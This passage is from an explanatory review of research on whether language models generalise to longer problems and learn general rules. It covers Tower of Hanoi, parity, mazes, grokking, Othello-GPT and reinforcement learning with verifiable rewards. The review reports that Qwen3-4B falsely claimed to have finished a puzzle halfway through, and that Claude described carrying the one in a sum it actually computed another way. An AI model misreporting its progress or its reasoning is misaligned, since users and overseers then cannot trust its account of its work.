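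*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that accumulated errors eventually make a model almost certain to get long multiplication wrong. Long multiplication multiplies the first number by each digit of the second and adds up the resulting rows. The proof assumes that the model gets each row wrong with some fixed probability and adds the rows perfectly. Wrong rows almost never add up to the right total by luck, so the chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% as the second number gets longer. The same would be true of a person with a fixed error rate, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon failure becomes likely. A model that gets one row in 1,000 wrong would still get about 90% of multiplications by a 100-digit number right.

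### Errors that depend on the length of the whole problem

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found failures that accumulated errors cannot explain in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. One of their tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A simple method that works at any length is to read from left to right, starting with "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1.

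Four of Google's LaMDA models, already trained on ordinary text, were fine-tuned (trained further) on this task with strings of 10 to 21 digits. Accuracy was high at those lengths and poor on longer strings, and the model with 64 billion parameters did hardly better than the one with 244 million.

In another version, every string had 30 digits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones got all strings in that range right, but did no better than guessing on the rest. Untrained positions can't explain the failure, because no test string was longer than the training strings. Accumulated errors can't explain it either, because the models also failed on strings with fewer ones than in training. Anil and colleagues think the models counted all the ones at once and had learned the right answer for each total, which didn't help them with totals they hadn't seen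 in training.

Fine-tuning the models to write out each step didn't stop accuracy from falling on longer strings. The researchers then added meaningless tokens to the strings so that short and long ones took up the same number of positions. This helped, but large failures remained. In long strings, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right in short strings. The error rate per step therefore depended on the length of the whole problem, whereas the baseline assumes it is constant.

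The largest LaMDA model did much better without fine-tuning. When the researchers rephrased parity as a story about people flipping a coin and put a few short worked examples in the prompt, the model could often follow up to 20 flips correctly. When they fine-tuned it with such examples in the prompt, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant. How a model learns a task can therefore determine whether its errors merely accumulate or become more frequent.

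### New maps and longer paths

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separated accumulated errors from other causes by asking small transformers for the shortest path between two places on a grid map with blocked roads. The models first learned which places are neighbours by training on random walks over all the maps, then learned shortest paths on only one map. They had to give the whole path as a list of directions, without a chain of thought.

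When paths were no longer than those seen in training, the models solved more than 90% of problems on maps where they had not been trained to find shortest paths. Their accuracy fell sharply on longer paths, even on the training map. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves within the training length and gave the model each half as a separate problem.

| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
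|---|---|---|
| One half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole path correct, if both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If errors within the halves were the only problem, the model should have solved about 80% of the longest paths, but it solved 53%. Even when it could solve both halves separately, it failed on the whole path about 40% of the time. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning the model can't reliably keep applying what it has learned. Untrained positions are an unlikely cause, because the random walks in the first stage of training were longer than any of the shortest paths the models learned from.

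The comparison probably exaggerates the instability somewhat. Splitting the path gives the model a point on a shortest path that it would otherwise have to find itself. The two halves can therefore be easier to solve than the whole problem, even for a model with a sound method.

#### What helped and what did not

Success on new maps was limited by coverage, which here means the share of places on the training map that appear in at least one training question (a simpler measure than k-coverage). Success levelled off at around 90% once coverage reached about 64%. When coverage was low, combining the same few places in more ways could not make up for it. With a small training budget, training on one solution to each of many questions led to 94% success, compared with 82% for 32 solutions to each of fewer questions.

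Adding a few longer examples to the training data largely fixed the failure on longer paths, which good coverage of places had not. When paths of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, accuracy on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. Adding many more paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little, and adding paths of 80 steps did harm. DataAlchemy's models also needed only a few examples to learn a missing combination. But 30-step paths are shorter than the 32- and 34-step paths added to training, so this fix extends the model's range slightly and doesn't teach it to handle paths of every length.

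Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never did better than the best model trained on example solutions. Generating ten answers and keeping the shortest or most common one raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell steeply as problems got longer. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which tested models that read images, is more favourable to reinforcement learning. On real maps, reinforcement learning improved planning over more than ten steps, while training on example solutions gave limited gains. There was still a sharp limit in the paper's artificial mazes. Tong and colleagues' models could not write a chain of thought, which is where reinforcement learning might help most.

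### Small grids and large grids

Accuracy can fall in a similar way when the size of a picture changes. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They trained three small models on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells or on grids larger than 16 by 16, using the same 123 families of rules for both.

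| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% |

The models' accuracy fell by 44, 40 and 59 percentage points from small grids to large ones. Part of this drop occurs because large grids are harder. Even after training on large grids, T5Gemma got only 33.9% of them right, so about 31 of its 59 points are not due to the mismatch between training and test. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and shows that training on the wrong size lowered accuracy by 41, 30 and 28 points.

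This is still a large drop in accuracy, but its cause is uncertain. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. If the large grids had four times as many cells as the small ones, a constant error rate per cell would reduce Qwen3's accuracy from 68.5% to 22%, close to the 24.3% observed. Nishat and colleagues report accuracy on whole grids, so we can't tell from their scores whether the error rate per cell rose.

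Accuracy fell less when models were trained on large grids and tested on small ones than in the reverse case. Qwen3 scored 14 points lower on small grids than on large ones, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 6 points lower, and T5Gemma scored 11 points higher.

### Learning length from another task

A model sometimes learns to handle longer problems in one task by practising another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, which did not by itself teach them to add longer numbers. The researchers then mixed in two simpler tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. In the best runs, the models could then do ordinary addition on numbers far longer than 16 digits, often about as long as those they could handle in the simpler tasks.

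Practice with long inputs was not enough by itself, since addition did not improve when the extra task was to copy the first of two long numbers. Where addition did improve, the models seem to have reused part of a procedure they had learned on longer inputs. The effect was unreliable, and some of the five runs with different random starting values showed little of it. Transfer worked best when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

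Ordinary text may provide some of this practice. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of SmolLM-360M, a small open model, on addition and on finding paths through mazes. The more pretraining a version had, the better it did on problems longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

Tools can also help. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models that read text in sequence learned to use a search command while working through networks of logical operations. They could then solve networks of 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in their training. With the search command, they can find a distant piece of information in one step, however long the input is.

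### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a study by researchers at Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models can handle long problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make longer at will:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.
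- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a line.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference to accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The team concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

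#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objects that a full list of moves may not fit in the model's answer. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the models' limit was 64,000. But most models failed before reaching nine disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models cut their answers short anyway. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

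That does not explain wrong moves. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model without a chain of thought. With seven disks, the model made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. Its output ended at move 63 with a statement that it had finished, though seven disks need 127 moves.

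Lawsen's other main objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had failed at an impossible task. The revised paper leaves out these cases, as well as Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran few trials. This shows the models could state the method, but such programs are common on the web and may well have been in their training data. Writing one is also a different task from carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake.

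#### How much of the collapse is accumulated error?

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a constant error rate per move can look like a collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed with nine. At the same error rate per move, it would solve about 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. With at most 25 attempts at each size, 3% is hard to tell from zero. Giving the models the solution method did not help them, which also fits this explanation, because a model can know the method and still make mistakes carrying it out.

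Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by always taking the most probable token, and R1 then failed at eight disks. However, the model should give almost the same answer every time with this setting, so the test is little more than one attempt per size.

The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a constant error rate. If a model made an error about once every 40 moves, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Either its errors became more frequent as the puzzle grew, or it had memorized the short solution.

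Models do worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because the web contains fewer River Crossing examples with many pairs, but they did not measure this. Lawsen argues instead that Hanoi takes many moves but each one is easy to choose.

#### The puzzles with a newer model

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves per request, and each new request started from the position reached so far. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of its answers was not the only problem. But errors could still accumulate, because the total number of moves was the same. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often made legal moves back and forth without reaching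 the goal.

In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, nearly as many moves as the eight-disk puzzle. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs, where the earlier models had failed, but it did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It could therefore carry out a long series of steps that followed an obvious pattern, but had trouble with shorter ones that needed more planning.

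### Longer tasks in practice

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that newer models can complete longer practical tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths beyond 16 hours.

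Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, but it failed at a puzzle with 255 simple moves. In practical work, a model can often check its results and correct mistakes, whereas a single illegal move ruins the puzzle. The time a task takes a person is also different from the number of steps in it, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how long the tasks in the models' training were. METR's figures are therefore evidence that models can do longer tasks, but not that they can do tasks longer than those they trained on.

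A task length measured at 50% success doesn't show how long a task the model can complete dependably. If errors came at a constant rate, a model that completes half of all 320-minute tasks would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 103 minutes.

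## Do models learn general rules or many special cases?

Suppose one model has stored the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and another has learned to add digit by digit and carry. Both get every such sum right, but only the second can work out 314 + 287. A third model might combine many partial rules, such as "two odd numbers make an even number" and "a number near 40 and a number near 60 make about 100". Together, these could identify the right answer to most sums like those it trained on.

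A test of sums below 100 can't distinguish these models, and neither can the training loss. The loss depends only on a network's answers, so it is the same for any two methods that give the same answers to the training examples. Such methods will usually agree on test questions from the same source too. To tell them apart, researchers have to test unfamiliar inputs or examine the network's internal workings.

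A program can even score almost perfectly without having learned anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

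### How a small network stops memorising

The clearest case of a network learning a general rule comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero after reaching a maximum. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation and tested them on the rest. In one run, the network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 updates but needed close to a million to do as well on the test examples. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

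Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its final method has three steps:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where k is a whole number, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
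2. It multiplies and combines these values for a and b to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using the identities taught in school trigonometry.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score based on $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, which is highest when c is the correct answer.

On a circle, a sum that reaches 113 starts again from zero, since 150/113 of a turn ends at the same place as 37/113. But one circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used five circles with different values of k and added the scores, so a wrong answer that scored almost as high as the right one on one circle scored much lower on others.

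The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its test results stayed poor. The test results improved only when it removed the memorised answers, by about pass 14,000. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. Power and colleagues found that networks took much longer to generalise when they trained on a smaller share of the table.

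### Board positions in Othello-GPT

A network can also learn the state of a game board that it is never shown. Othello is a board game in which players capture each other's disks by trapping them between their own. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games, each given as a list of squares without the board or the rules. The trained network chose an illegal next move about once in 10,000 predictions.

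The researchers picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network still almost always chose legal moves in games that began that way, so it had not simply memorised the games.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The best probes identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of about 2%. To check that the network used this information, they altered its activity so that one disk appeared to have changed colour. Its predicted moves then mostly matched the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

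Vafa and colleagues compared this network, which was trained on random games, with one that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained on championship games. The two had looked similar in tests of legal moves and in probes of the board. But when they replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the random-game network still played almost perfectly, while the championship network failed at once. Champions avoid most bad moves, so their games contain few of the positions that follow such moves.

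### Documents that show how to solve a problem

Researchers can also look for general rules by checking which training documents affect a model's answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a document counted slightly more in training. It ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and to simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

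The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and 0%. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem also tended to influence its answers to slope problems with different numbers. Many of these documents showed the procedure as a formula or computer code.

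This is good evidence that the models did not solve these problems by recalling the answers. It doesn't show that they learned the general procedure, since a worked example can also teach a rule that only works for some numbers. Five million documents are also a small part of the training data, and influence functions only approximate the effects of retraining.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

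Several large models seem to do arithmetic neither by looking up stored answers nor by using the method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied models including Llama 3 8B. They replaced parts of a model's internal activity on one problem with its activity on another problem, and recorded which replacements changed the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's accuracy.

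Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern and made the answers that fit it more likely. For example, on the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responded because the result lies between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 possible answers. A second rule that the result ends in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third that it has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would leave only 158. This way, no single neuron has to compute the answer. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem, accuracy on that problem fell more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons.

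In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that its components split the work in a similar way. One group estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, which doesn't match the process the researchers traced.

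The last-digit component was active when the model solved sums written with a plus sign and also when it had to work out a journal volume's year from the volume number, which requires the same addition. A stored special case can therefore be useful in many settings.

A model that relied on this method alone would be reliable on short sums but fail on long ones. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate has to be within about five of the right answer. That is easy with two-digit numbers but much harder with six-digit numbers, whose sum can be almost two million.

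However, rules and special cases are not always easy to tell apart. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence that GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers partly as positions on circles, much as the network for modular addition does. A neuron that responds to every tenth number could implement one of many separate rules or a small part of the circular method.

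### Taxi routes without a map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a map from directions alone, using the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They created routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and wrote each one as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and random walks.

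All three transformers chose a legal turn nearly every time. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. Probes could identify the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced some turns with random legal ones, two of the transformers made illegal turns on far more routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with changes | Random walks |
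|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The drop to 69% is worse than it looks. The shortest paths in the training data average a little under 40 turns, so if the test routes were similar, about two-thirds of them had no detour. The model therefore seems to have failed on nearly every route with even one detour.

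Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, but even the transformer trained on random walks met this standard only half the time. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the routes it produced, and they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the transformer's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the transformer had no coherent map.

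#### An accurate map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal workings of the random-walk model and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the model represented each intersection with a distinct pattern of activity. From these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

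They also tested whether the model used the patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its real position with the pattern for another intersection, from which the destination lay in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been correct from that other intersection. When they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead, the model chose that move 8% of the time.

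The model's errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position on this map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a limited space, so their patterns overlap. On familiar routes, the signal for the true position stands out. The signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The model could then mistake one intersection for another and choose a turn that was legal only at the other one. Only 0.1% of positions on ordinary routes met these conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw the map.

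The comparison with random errors was misleading because the model's mistakes were concentrated on difficult routes and depended on which intersections it confused. Such mistakes could distort a reconstructed map more than random errors would.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the routes in that test still failed, so weak position signals don't fully explain the failures.

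Their defence also applies only to the random-walk models. In the model trained on shortest paths, they could identify just 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. This is a stricter measure than the 91% reported earlier, which was an average over test cases and came from a different kind of probe.

### Planets without gravity

It is possible to predict a planet's path without knowing the law that governs it, as Kepler showed in the 17th century when he described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They trained it on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

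The researchers then trained the same transformer a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, one of which was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they gave another model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program recovered Newton's law.

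That comparison may be unfair to the transformer, because a planet's own mass has very little effect on its orbit. In principle, the mass can be worked out from the Sun's slight movement. But the transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. It may therefore have been impossible to work out the masses of many planets from the data. This wouldn't explain errors in the direction of the force, which always points towards the Sun, but it could explain many of the errors in the force's strength.

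The five formulas also describe a single network's predictions. They show that those predictions follow no simple law, but they don't show that the network contains five different laws.

Othello avoids the problem of missing information, because the list of moves determines the whole board. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on Othello games and then on other tasks that depend on the board. When a network had to reproduce the board, it often got some disks wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal next moves. It had apparently kept the information it needed for its original task and lost some of the rest.

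Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. The model could still tell these intersections apart, and the similarity made it more robust because confusing two of them does not lead to an illegal turn. A model can therefore group situations by what is allowed next and still have an accurate map.

### Mazes in two formats

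A model that builds a general representation of a maze should solve it about equally well however the prompt describes it. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models 50 mazes of each size in two text formats: a list of which cells connect, and a grid of characters showing walls and open paths. The table shows the models' accuracy when prompted to reason step by step.

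| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 7 × 7, list | 7 × 7, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models use methods tied to one format. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini both scored exactly 16% on the 7 × 7 grids, with or without instructions to reason. Such different models may have reached the same score under different prompts because of how the researchers drew the grids or marked the answers. They accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the stored solution, although some mazes had several possible routes.

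When 5 × 5 mazes were presented as lists of connections, Gemini solved 8% of them without instructions to reason and 86% with them. A model can search such a list step by step in writing, without picturing the maze.

Li and colleagues also trained small T5 models on mazes of one size and tested them on other sizes. After training on 5 × 5 mazes, a model solved 81% of new mazes of that size but only 9% of 9 × 9 mazes. A model trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 54% of mazes of that size and 78% of 5 × 5 mazes. Larger mazes are harder, but the gap between 9% and 54% on 9 × 9 mazes comes from the training data.

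Language models also have trouble reversing a route. *TurnBack* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the return routes models gave neither led back to the starting point nor resembled the best route. By contrast, the small transformers in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* could infer reverse steps, but only after long training on a simple world.

### What decides which solution forms

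The variety of the training data seems to matter most. Beckmann and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of route, using the detour test that most often forced the taxi away from its destination.

| Training routes and model | Intersections identified reliably | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with changes, large model | 17.1% | 0.2% |
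| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 77.5% |

A network trained on shortest paths gets no examples of what happens after a wrong turn. Random walks reach the same intersection in many ways and leave it in many directions, which gives the network more evidence about how the streets connect. This fits the finding that small models learn a combination more easily when its parts have appeared in many shared contexts (k-coverage). Random Othello games likewise reach the same position in more ways, and continue from it with more different moves, than championship games do.

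However, the more varied data sets were also larger. They contained 91 million random walks, 31 million altered shortest paths and 2.9 million ordinary ones. The 20 million random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by more than a hundred to one. To separate the effects of variety and quantity, researchers would have to train models on the same number of examples of each kind.

Longer training can replace memorised answers with a general method, as it did in modular addition. A smaller taxi model first learned to choose legal turns and later learned to distinguish individual intersections. But longer training doesn't always have this effect. Nikankin and colleagues found the same mixture of small rules in Pythia-6.9B early in training and at the end.

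Model size has the least consistent effect. Among the models trained on random walks, the smaller one had an equally accurate map and lost track of its position about a third as often. Ruis and colleagues' results slightly favor larger models, since the larger of their two models relied less on documents that contained the answer.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest language models. The network that learned modular addition was trained on the same few thousand sums repeatedly, whereas most passages probably appear only a few times in a large model's training. Common procedures recur in many texts, so a similar change might still occur, but nobody has tracked it across the training of a leading model. Methods for examining large networks are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues said that theirs gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they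 tried.

Outside researchers therefore rely mostly on behaviour. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. It may have had no general representation of the arrangements, or it may have had one and failed to use it reliably, as the taxi model did with its map.

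Reasoning models make this question even harder to answer, because they can write out a general method step by step even if the network handles each step through special cases.

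## Have reasoning training and newer models removed the failures?

Many of the failures described so far involve models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models score far higher on hard tests. Much of that progress came with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or programming problems and rewards the correct ones.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training teaches a model new methods or only makes it choose more reliably among those it learned in pretraining. If it only improves the choice, gaps left by the pretraining data would remain.

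### One attempt and 256 attempts

Average accuracy can't settle the question, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries gets almost no credit for it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Imagine a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 1%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%.

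| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 45% | 61.3% |

The model is now four times as likely to be right on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts, it will probably fail to solve the second problem, which it would almost certainly have solved before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained one's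 when both had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are very unlikely there because programs have to pass a series of tests.

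Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the original model and found them typical of the original's own output, but they checked only two problems. Researchers also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The resulting model beat the original at every number of attempts, so the network itself was not the limit.

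In a later study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the original model wrote the answers, but researchers substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The result shows that the original model can carry out most of a solution, but not that it could have found the solution alone, because a few tokens may decide whether a solution succeeds.

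Studies of the networks' internal activity disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the models' final choice of output but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning were inactive early in training and active at the end, and interprets them as evidence of new abilities.

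### When a rare success becomes a new ability

Some researchers argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting point, because it only strengthens answers the model already produces. This is strictly true but rules out very little. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model normally gives every token some probability, so every finite answer has a probability above zero from the start. That includes a correct proof of an unsolved theorem. The practical question is whether anyone could find the answer in a realistic number of attempts.

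*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, such as building a factory that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If its success rate had been one in 4,000, the chance of seeing no success in all 12,800 attempts would have been only about 4%.

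Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here because no attempt earned a reward, so the researchers first rewarded programs for each test case they passed. When this stopped helping, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more updates, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. Then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%, much like the delayed improvement (grokking) in small networks that learn modular addition.

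Going from less than one success in 4,000 attempts to success on nearly every attempt is, in practice, a new ability. But the improvement depended on people designing a reward for partial success, which many problems don't allow. In a second set of tasks, simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and some new combinations of skills, but mostly failed when a problem needed an unusual approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found even less transfer in mathematics. Its models became good at separate skills but usually failed at problems that required two of them together, and scored close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

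### Does longer training help?

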